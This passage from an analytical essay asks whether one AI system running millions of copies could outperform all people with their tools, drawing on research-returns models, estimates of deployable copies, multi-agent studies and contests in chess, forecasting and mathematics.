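Growth economists summarise the net effect in one number. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, N researchers make progress at a rate proportional to

N^p,

where p is normally between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if p is 1, raises it by 41 per cent if p is 0.5, and raises it by 19 per cent if p is 0.25. Trammell used the square root, p = 0.5, as an illustration in an interview with Epoch AI. Yudkowsky's guess that researchers who think a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster corresponds to a p of about 0.57, if speed counts like numbers.

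Measuring p is difficult because ideas also get harder to find as technology advances. Let A be the level of technology, b the strength of this effect, and c a constant. Technology then grows at the rate

g = cN^p / A^b.

For g to stay constant, p times the growth rate of N has to equal b times g. Trammell cites the 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which found that over the last century research inputs had to grow about three times as fast as productivity. That makes b about 3p, but it doesn't determine either number. For example, p = 1 and b = 3 fit the record exactly as well as p = 0.5 and b = 1.5.

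Published estimates often concern the ratio p/b, known as the returns to research effort, which is about a third in this case. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* mentions studies of whole economies, computer hardware, crop yields and biomedical research. A ratio above one could make automated research grow ever faster, while a ratio below one would make it slow down. The ratio doesn't measure how ten million researchers compare with eight billion at one moment.

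Evidence from the distant past seems to support a high p. Trammell describes a 1993 study which found that, over the last million years, each doubling of the population doubled productivity's growth rate. Taken at face value, this means that p was about 1 and that ideas weren't getting harder to find. But Trammell calls the data "really sketchy", and growth in that period mostly meant more people living in much the same way, whereas modern growth depends on new kinds of goods.

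### The ceiling

Whatever the value of p, the formula fails for very large groups, because it allows progress to be arbitrarily fast given enough researchers. Trammell thinks this can't be right, because there is a limit to what even an infinite number of engineers could achieve in five minutes. He proposes that useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools can divide, coordinate and recombine. If those tools can keep 100,000 researchers usefully busy, the next 900,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

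More computing power doesn't remove this ceiling, because running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result is infeasible. Trammell gives the example of a model with ten trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. With today's storage technology, a device that held them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

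A second kind of ceiling comes from resources that researchers share, such as computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which AI research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments, and neither can fully replace the other. With computing power fixed and one plausible setting of the formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30 times. If the two inputs have equal weight, progress is 2.8 times as fast with ten times as many researchers, 10 times as fast with a thousand times as many, and 24 times as fast with a million times as many. The effective p thus falls from about 0.44 for the first tenfold increase to about 0.12 between a thousandfold and a millionfold. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* finds more generally that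 the speed-up in any field depends on the share of its tasks that AI does, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

A constant p can also be too pessimistic. Trammell attributes much of the human ceiling to slow communication between brains, because people find it hard to divide a big project when each only faintly understands the whole. Language, writing and the internet reduced this problem. AI could reduce it much further, because developers can build one larger, fully integrated mind, whereas an employer can only hire more people.

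### How many copies one developer could run

In October 2025 Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated the number at about 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch estimated from OpenAI's hardware and message traffic that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. Epoch combined the two methods to produce its estimate.

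These workers can replace people only on tasks that the model can do, so 7 million of them couldn't have taken over 7 million jobs. Even so, 7 million is about 70 times the 100,000 or so workers we get by dividing the same hardware's operations per second by 10^15, the figure for one brain. (Epoch reports a difference of about 500-fold, which doesn't match the figures in its post.) Counting operations may therefore greatly underestimate how much work AI chips can do on the tasks that suit them.

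A newer estimate, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), is based on the supply of memory chips, which limits the production of AI hardware. It calculates how many agents could run at once on the hardware made with the memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 to 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Because they would run around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

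Those are worldwide totals. OpenAI had about 11 per cent of the hardware at the end of 2025. A developer with that share could run roughly 4 to 19 million frontier agents if it used all its chips for them, so ten million copies is a reasonable number for one system in the late 2020s.

Others expect fewer copies but faster ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the hardware used to train a model could run millions of copies of it by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed (quoted in *Counting AGIs*). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed with 6 per cent of its computing power.

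### Ten million copies against 8.2 billion people

Let q be the amount one copy gets done in a year, compared with one person who has the usual tools. If both groups combine their efforts with the same p, ten million copies match 8.2 billion people when

q × (10^7)^p = (8.2 × 10^9)^p, so q = 820^p.

Each copy has to be worth 820 people if p is 1, about 29 if p is 0.5, and about 5 if p is 0.25. The table gives the required q for other numbers of copies.

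| Copies in the system | p = 1 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8,200 | 860 | 91 | 9.5 |
| 10 million | 820 | 150 | 29 | 5.4 |
| 171 million | 48 | 18 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 billion | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Strong diminishing returns make the threshold easier to reach, although people usually cite them as a reason to doubt AI. A small p limits the combined ability of eight billion people more than that of ten million copies, so it shrinks the advantage of the larger group.

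Under this formula, running copies faster helps more than adding copies, because speed multiplies q directly. At p = 0.5, a million copies need a q of 91. If they think 50 times faster than people and nothing else slows them down, each has to be only 1.8 times as productive as a person per hour of its own thinking. If a company can use the same chips to run either 50 million copies at human speed or one million at 50 times human speed, the fast copies get about seven times as much done. This advantage shrinks when they have to wait for an experiment or a delivery.

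The assumption that both sides have the same p is the weakest part of the calculation. If p is 0.5 for people and only 0.25 for copies, each copy has to be as productive as about 1,600 people. If the values are reversed, a copy needs only about a tenth of a person's productivity. So a modest difference in how well the two groups cooperate changes the answer by a factor of 17,000, more than Carlsmith's whole range for the computing power of the brain. Anyone who gives a date for the threshold implicitly assumes something about this difference.

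The formula also assumes that eight billion people work on one problem, which never happens. Most people produce ordinary goods and services, where twice as many workers with twice the equipment get about twice as much done. For that kind of work p is close to 1, and each copy would have to do the work of about 820 people. In a small research field, however, the copies could outnumber the people. Epoch estimates that the leading AI laboratories have about 10,000 employees in total. Seven million copies would outnumber them 700 to one, so at p = 0.5 the copies would match the employees even if each copy were only 4 per cent as productive as an employee. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly predicts that automated AI researchers will outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after they become possible. Greater numbers don't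 help with a task that the copies cannot do at all.

Finally, the formula leaves out the other AI systems on the human side. Under version C, people can use rival models, and a discovery that improves every model makes both sides more capable. A high q can therefore make up for smaller numbers only if it comes from something the rest of the world doesn't have.

### When copies make the same mistakes

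A crowd's average guess is often better than a typical member's because individual errors cancel out. This works less well if everyone tends to err in the same direction. Suppose N judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. Their average is then as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent judges. This can never exceed 1/r, however large N becomes. If r is 0.1 for copies of one model, ten million of them are worth ten independent judges. If r is 0.01 for people, a large crowd of them is worth a hundred.

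These correlations are invented, and averaging guesses is only one kind of teamwork. Correlation isn't a problem for ten million copies that each prove a different theorem, but it matters when a system has to choose a research direction or decide whether its own proof is right. Trammell considers the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation. He thinks Einstein and his fellow physicist Niels Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins could have. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams, since they can retrain an artificial network far more freely than anyone can change a brain.

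### Experiments with groups of people

Anita Woolley and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on group ability, published in 2010 as *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and a single factor explained about 43 per cent of the variation. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the cleverest member. Groups scored higher if they included more women and if their members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking more evenly.

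Later researchers disagreed about both findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data in 2017 and found little support for a general factor. That same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the number of women made no reliable difference. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They again found a robust general factor, and concluded that how members collaborated mattered more than their individual skill.

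If Bates and Gupta are right, recruiting better members is the surest way to improve a group, which favours a system whose copies are all as good as its best one. But a system of brilliant copies could still be a poor team if Woolley and Riedl are right. We can't infer the value of p for large populations from the experiments, because their participants worked in small groups and only briefly.

### Experiments with groups of agents

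Agents are easier to study, since a researcher can give a team and a single agent the same model and budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents worked alone or in one of four kinds of team: independent, where they didn't communicate; centralised, where a coordinator directed them; decentralised, where they talked to each other; and hybrid, which combined the last two. Tools, prompts and computing power were the same throughout, so the differences in performance came from how the agents were organised.

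Teams of agents outperformed a single agent when their organisation suited the task, but otherwise did worse. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and market data separately, and a centralised team scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. The largest loss was in step-by-step planning in a game based on Minecraft, where each action changes what is possible next, and every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45 per cent of the tasks. More capable models did better on average under all five arrangements, so improving the model is a safer way to raise performance than adding agents.

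*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the size of teams that build applications. The average number of tokens used per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose because coordination used more tokens than the extra agents saved. Total token use kept growing with team size. A team of eight doesn't necessarily produce the best application, but it is far smaller than a team of ten million.

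Ramez Naam, whose essay on people and their tools supplied the first premise of the case for the highest threshold, is sceptical about large groups of agents. His *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that adding agents solves many problems faster but does little to help them solve harder ones, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from 100 parallel agents than experiments have shown, and that the gap grows to orders of magnitude when he extrapolates to a billion agents.

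Naam grants that there is less experimental data than he would like, and a curve measured on at most a few hundred agents is weak evidence of how a billion would perform. One apparent counterexample is OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents. This suggests that a swarm can solve a very hard problem, but it's unclear how much the number of agents contributed, because nobody has published how a few copies of the same model would have done. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, doubts that any of this matters much while the models keep improving.

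If Naam is right about today's agents, each extra copy adds little on hard problems. The yearly growth in agent capacity that Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* raises output only about 2.1-fold at p = 0.5 and 1.5-fold at p = 0.25. But Naam's evidence is about copies, so it would count against the system crossing the threshold only if people combine their efforts better than copies do. Nobody has tested the two on the same problems at a comparable scale.

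Trammell suggests an experiment that would at least measure p for agents. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and see how much progress each group made in a fixed time. Fixing the time separates the diminishing returns of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of a problem that people have already worked on for years. They could also see how much larger a group can grow with better coordination tools before extra agents merely repeat each other's work.

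### What each side has that the other lacks

People take about twenty years to train, and each has to learn everything from scratch. A new copy of an AI model starts with the same training as the others and, as Trammell points out, can read their code and experiment logs without months of introduction. If a developer trains the model to do something new, every later copy can do it, while a surgeon who masters an operation has to teach it to one trainee at a time. Copies also presumably won't leave to found a competitor, and some economic models treat such retention as a great help to research. Trammell therefore expects a large, one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once when machines take over from people. If the population of copies grew fast enough, it would then reach the new limit.

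Because people have bodies and live billions of different lives, they know things that no document contains, such as what a farmer learns about the soil of one valley over forty years. Vinding, whom Sotala quotes, argues that most of what people do in the economy depends on this kind of knowledge, from turning the right knobs on an oil rig to reading a colleague's face. People learned it by trial and error, and much of it exists only in their habits and in how their organisations work. A system can't deduce it from general principles, however many copies of itself it runs.

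Sotala replies that this kind of know-how is largely pattern recognition, and AI was already improving fast at that when he wrote. He expected businesses to install more sensors and rebuild their processes around AI, as Amazon did with warehouses whose layout people find unintuitive. The old know-how would then become obsolete before anyone had to copy it. He seems right about warehouses and data centres, because one owner controls the building and can measure everything in it. Hospitals and farms are harder to rebuild. The system also needs permission to install the sensors, and under version C the people who can give it belong to the side the system is being compared with.

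## Testing one system against people with tools

Two kinds of test would show whether one system exceeds people with their tools. In a contest, the system and a large group of people get the same tasks, and the people may use every tool except the system, as in version C. A contribution test compares what the system gets done alone with what people and the system get done together, as in version D. A system could win every contest while people still improved its work, so neither test can replace the other. Both tests exist only on a scale far smaller than humanity, in chess, forecasting, mathematics and AI research.

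### Chess

In the 1999 match that Yudkowsky cites, Garry Kasparov played one game of chess over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and they chose each of their moves by vote. They had 18 hours for each vote, and the game lasted 62 moves and four months.

The World Team was better organised than a crowd of voters. Four young players recommended moves, and one, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a shared tree of everybody's suggestions and refutations. The tree reduced duplicated work and gave voters an argument for each recommendation. Voters followed her advice on every move from 10 to 50. Russian grandmasters contributed analysis, and volunteers ran chess programs on many computers at once. Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

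A later computer calculation proved that the position after 50 moves was a draw with best play. On the 54th move the voters followed Krush into a losing line, although another of the four had recommended a move that would have held the draw. The chess programs of 1999 gave worthless advice in this kind of endgame.

The match is structured like version C, with Kasparov in place of the system, except that he sometimes consulted two other players. One exceptional player beat a large group with tools, but the group came within a few votes of a draw. The result is weak evidence about projects that people can divide among themselves.

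IBM's Deep Blue lost a six-game match to Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997. Both matches were against one person without a computer, so they tested only the lowest threshold.

Chess tournaments that let people and programs play as a team came closer to testing what people contribute. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than strength at chess. The best teams at the time were stronger than the best programs playing alone, so people did add something.

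It is harder to tell whether people still add anything to chess programs' play. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use programs, which are now far stronger than any person. The players still decide which lines the program should examine and for how long, and they look for openings that lead to positions it evaluates incorrectly. At the highest level, the great majority of games end in draws. People may now add almost nothing, or they may add something that never affects the result because chess is a draw when both sides play well. A contribution test can distinguish these explanations only if its tasks leave room for a better result.

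### When people and AI work together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination generally beat both when people were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

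People who can use a system can always match it in principle. Participants in the hotel experiment would have matched the AI by accepting every answer, but they didn't know when it was right. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI they used is outdated. They also mostly tested individuals rather than organisations that could learn when to trust a system.

Later work found the same problem with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74, while GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reported a better result for people with AI. Among 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI produced product ideas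 about as good as those of two-person teams without it. But the study measured how much AI helps people, so it didn't include the comparison needed here, which is with AI working alone.

Version B, in which people keep computers but no AI, is also becoming an unrealistic baseline for mathematics. Epoch AI found that authors acknowledged using AI in 25 per cent of mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. In 6 per cent, they credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

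*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how a mathematician, Q. Tang, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof and OpenAI's Codex to review it. A separate checker, OSVerify, then caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by OpenAI's tools found nothing wrong, but OSVerify caught another error that broke the proof. OpenAI's models apparently missed each other's mistakes, as one would expect if their errors are correlated. In a contest under version C, only the human side would have the independent checker.

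### Forecasting

Forecasting suits contests because forecasts can be checked against what happens, without trusting a judge. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80 per cent scores 0.04, and one who gave it 50 per cent scores 0.25.

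In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues compared the combined forecasts of twelve language models with those of 925 people on 31 questions and found no significant difference in accuracy. When they gave two of the models the human crowd's median forecast, the models' accuracy improved by 17 to 28 per cent. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate. In 2024, people could therefore still improve the models' forecasts, even though the models had matched them in accuracy.

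A harder opponent is a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. On the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in October 2025, their combined Brier score was 0.081 and the best language model's was 0.101 (lower is better). The forecasting site Metaculus runs a public cup each season. The best AI entry came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI won for the first time in 2026.

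The entrants may use other AI, so the cup resembles version C for each of them separately. An AI that finishes first has beaten each entrant individually, but the comparison that matters is with the group's combined forecast, made with the best tools the group can get. An entrant who can see the crowd's current forecast before answering is also using the human side's work. A machine can also revise its forecasts on every question each morning, which volunteers with jobs seldom do. That advantage might disappear if somebody paid the people to work the same number of hours.

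### GPT-6 Astra and the 68 Erdős problems

Solving problems that nobody has solved seems to test an AI system against all of humanity at once. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists them. By the summer of 2026, AI had settled several, but the evidence was hard to judge. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures. Companies also often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians helped.

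Bloom therefore chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult conjectures still open in August 2026. Epoch AI gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The models had no human help or internet access, but they had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

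A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. With so few successes, Astra's true success rate under these rules could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. Its lead over the other models is more solid than the score suggests, because Epoch AI ran Astra on the same two problems again, with varying budgets and set-ups, and it solved them in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300.

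With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by finding a way to construct sets in which the largest number is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

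According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. They produced two and a half times as many solutions for about eleven times the money, though some of that money was spent solving the same problems again. Epoch AI concluded that AI breakthroughs on problems of this quality were "real but still fairly uncommon".

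Astra was measured against everyone who had tried these problems before, with whatever tools they had, which for most of the problems' history meant version A or B. This was not a proper contest, because no group of mathematicians received the same problems, money and time. The comparison favours Astra on cost. A limit of $300 pays for perhaps a day of a mathematician's time, and nobody would expect a mathematician to settle one of these problems in a day. Astra produced two solutions for $20,000, or about $10,000 each, excluding the cost of training it.

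The score may also understate Astra's ability, because writing a proof in Lean is a large task in itself. Another OpenAI model's disproof of one of Erdős's conjectures about distances between points took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, whether by people, AI or both. A newer, unreleased OpenAI model solved many of them. If "the system" means Astra alone, the rest of the world overtook it within two months. If it means everything OpenAI runs, the new model's solutions count as the system's own. The right definition depends on whether the models share goals and information, which a table of solved problems doesn't show.

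### Why an unsolved problem has not defeated humanity

An open problem is one with no known solution, but not everybody has tried to solve it, and sometimes somebody has already solved it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

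Other problems are open because hardly anybody has worked on them. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure until his website made them popular, and that AI solved them with small changes to well-known methods. He notes a few exceptions, including the one about distances, which were famous and had been the subject of many papers. He chose the 68 partly to exclude the obscure ones.

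Humanity has spent very little of its time on even a famous problem. Suppose a hundred mathematicians have each spent a full year on one. The world's 8.2 billion people live through those hundred person-years in 0.4 seconds. If only research mathematicians count, and there are 50,000 of them, they could supply the same effort in less than a day. These figures are invented, but no plausible change to them would make the effort spent on one problem comparable to what humanity could provide.

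Mathematicians also leave problems alone for good reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by constructing a fluid flow that breaks down. Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the equations of physics, calls this technically impressive but says it teaches us little about real fluids (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Before computers could help, he would have considered it "professional malpractice" to encourage anyone to construct such a solution by hand.

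This argument weakens the claim that AI has beaten humanity, but it doesn't make the achievement small. By Klainerman's account, OpenAI may have used as many as 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives the time as about 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work full-time in 440 years. People could in theory organise such an effort, but they almost never do, so a system that can do it on demand has an ability that humanity lacks in practice.

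How much the system did alone is disputed. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. Scientific American traced the key step in one of Astra's results to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. All mathematicians build on earlier papers, so this doesn't make the result less of an achievement, but it does mean that an open problem tests a system that has access to published human work.

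### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 "families" of results, which can include alternative proofs and consequences of the main result. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9 per cent of the problems. OpenAI said each result used, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says some of the best-known results didn't follow the standard procedure. All these figures come from OpenAI itself.

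OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One paper had a wrong sign that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

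Specialists reached a similar verdict on a smaller set. OSVerify, the checker that caught the errors in Tang's proof, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI had missed these mistakes in its own review. The specialists confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held.

A Lean proof is much stronger evidence, although somebody still has to check that the statement it proves is the intended one. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI models found mistakes in 11 of its 50 Lean translations of published theorems, after its compilers had reviewed them by hand. The public library that supplied 50 of Epoch AI's 68 statements has had 511 such corrections, out of 3,604 statements. Mistakes can also occur when a Lean proof is translated into prose. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge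 showed that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

A correct theorem may also fall short of its announcement. In October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists mathematically. A committee of physicists kept the 1,147 pages private for a month while examining them. After the proof's release, the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* called the exercise a publicity stunt. It argues that, contrary to some claims, the construction doesn't settle half of the official prize problem, and that the part OpenAI linked to the Standard Model has nothing to do with that model.

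The manuscripts are good evidence that one developer's system can settle many open problems for little money, though the exact number is uncertain. The comparison is again with people's past efforts, mostly under version A or B, and people may never have worked on some of the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that certain questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had generated them itself.

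If it did, this would weaken one of the main arguments that people remain necessary. Klainerman holds that AI is good at answering questions people have already formulated, using concepts they have already developed. He compares the nineteenth-century mathematicians Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and Galois explained why by creating a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. In Klainerman's view, machines may take over work like Abel's and leave work like Galois's to people. Adamczewski and Bloom likewise note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them.

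That was a fair description of the record in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) observed that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. The evidence since then is less clear. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) studied 38 families from the October release and extracted methods that might count as new mathematical tools, but it didn't independently check the main proofs behind some of them. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls such confidence irresponsible. Mathematicians could test his own view by seeing whether they come to use concepts from these manuscripts in work unrelated to the original problems, but that will take years.

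On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. Both came with Lean versions, and Anthropic's passed three independent checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), though there was no record of a full check by mathematicians. If both proofs are correct, neither company's system exceeded people with all other tools on this problem, because those tools included the other company's system.

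### How much people still contribute to AI research

AI developers have begun to publish figures on the share of their own research that AI systems do. These figures are the closest thing to contribution tests in AI research, the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" | under 1 per cent in February 2026, 26 per cent in August | self-reported by Anthropic, which used its own models as raters |
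| OpenAI's successful agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours that needed human intervention | over half | self-reported by OpenAI |
| Agents' answers to research questions from two unpublished papers | the original authors rejected both | independent researchers, Kirgis and colleagues |

Claude does the work it "leads" under human supervision, so 26 per cent is not the share that would continue without people. It isn't a measure of speed either. If the work Claude leads took no time and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The six-month rise from under 1 per cent is more striking than the 26 per cent itself, but Anthropic chose both the definition and the raters.

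OpenAI's figure, which Help Net Security reported in September 2026, counts only tasks that succeeded. Agents completed fewer than half of those without help, so the share of all attempted tasks that they completed alone must be lower. The same month, OpenAI said that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The number of human interventions doesn't measure their value. A person who spends one minute telling an agent that it has misread the question may save a week of computing, while another may approve a step that was already right. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently doubled about every month. That measures only how much they use the agents, and they might use them just as heavily for work of little value.

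Kirgis and colleagues ran the most informative test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

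Here people with the usual tools beat the system at judging what research is worthwhile, although the agents could do all the programming themselves. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. The study can't show how the same agents would have done with an hour of advice from an experienced researcher, a comparison that would measure what people add.

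### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have three groups rather than two: the system alone, people with every tool except the system, and people with every tool including it. Comparing the first two gives the contest, and comparing the system alone with the third group shows what people add. None of the cases above had all three groups with equal resources. Anyone designing such a test, or reading about one, should check the following:

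- Equal time and cost. Each group gets the same deadline and the same budget, and the organisers count wages, computing and failed attempts. They should repeat the test with several budgets and deadlines, since the winner may depend on them.
- Tools stated in advance. The organisers list what people may use, including rival AI models, and give them time to learn it. They also state which data the system has, and whether any person may correct it.
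- Breadth of tasks. Somebody whom neither side controls draws the tasks from many fields before the test. The tasks should include physical work and choosing questions as well as answering them, with enough room at the top for a better answer to show.
- Large, organised groups. The people work as companies and laboratories do, with managers and specialists, because a crowd of strangers voting on chess moves is a poor stand-in for an industry.
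- Independent scoring. Judges who don't know which group produced an answer decide whether it is right and whether it is worth having. The organisers then publish every result, including the tasks on which all three groups failed.

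## Judging whether one system could outgrow everyone else

A system that loses every contest today could win them all later if it improves faster than everyone else. One question is whether a single system more capable than all people and their tools could exist at all. Another is whether any one system would get that far while the rest of the world, with AI of its own, keeps improving too. Even if such a system is possible, the rest of the world might keep up, because much of what makes one system better also reaches its rivals.

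### Whether such a system can exist

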